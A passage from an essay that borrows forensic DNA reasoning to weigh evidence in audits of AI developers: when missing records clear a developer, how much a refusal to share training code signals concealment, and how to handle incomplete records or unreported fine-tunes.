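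A complete set of records with no sign of a probe can also clear a developer. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* notes that a lack of evidence is sometimes evidence of absence, but that it takes a proper evaluation to decide when. If the examiner has the full training code and reproduces the released model by rerunning it, a hidden probe is unlikely in the part of the process that the code covers. Finding no probe in a folder of configuration files selected by the developer is much weaker evidence.

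### When a refusal is informative

Someone might reply that this standard is impossible to meet, because an examiner may never see the code or the messages, and a developer with something to hide will withhold them. On this view, the examiner should treat a refusal to share them as evidence of guilt, because otherwise a developer could defeat any accusation by saying nothing.

The reply is partly right. A refusal is evidence to the extent that developers who are hiding something refuse more often than those who aren't. Suppose an examiner asks for every internal message about a model, and 95% of guilty developers would refuse, but so would 80% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so the refusal is almost no evidence of guilt. Innocent developers have good reasons to refuse, since the messages may contain trade secrets, customers' data or details that would help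 someone attack the company's systems.

Now suppose the examiner asks only for the reward code and configuration of one training run. An independent inspector would read them on the developer's premises and report only whether a probe's output entered the reward. The developer had agreed to such inspections in advance and has allowed them for other models. If 5% of innocent developers and 60% of guilty ones would refuse this request, a guilty developer is 12 times as likely to refuse as an innocent one. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an examiner should make a request as narrow and easy to grant as possible before drawing any conclusion from the answer.

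Even a developer who refuses in this way may be hiding something else, such as the use of copyrighted books or an embarrassing mistake in the run. If such reasons are common, more innocent developers will refuse, which lowers the ratio. The examiner should also check whether the records exist. A small company that overwrote its logs to save space isn't refusing to share them, but deleting them after receiving the request is much more suspicious.

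A guilty developer can also hand over incomplete records. This becomes more attractive as examiners give more weight to refusals, so a high ratio may not last once developers know about it. Technical checks on what the developer supplies, such as rerunning the code, then matter more than whether the developer cooperated.

If the developer stays silent, the examiner still has to consider an innocent explanation. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* describes how a scientist who gets no meaningful information from the defence can choose a reasonable alternative consistent with the defence's best case. When details are missing, Biedermann and colleagues recommend weighting each possibility by its probability and updating the result if more information arrives. An examiner could treat a possible unreported fine-tune the same way.
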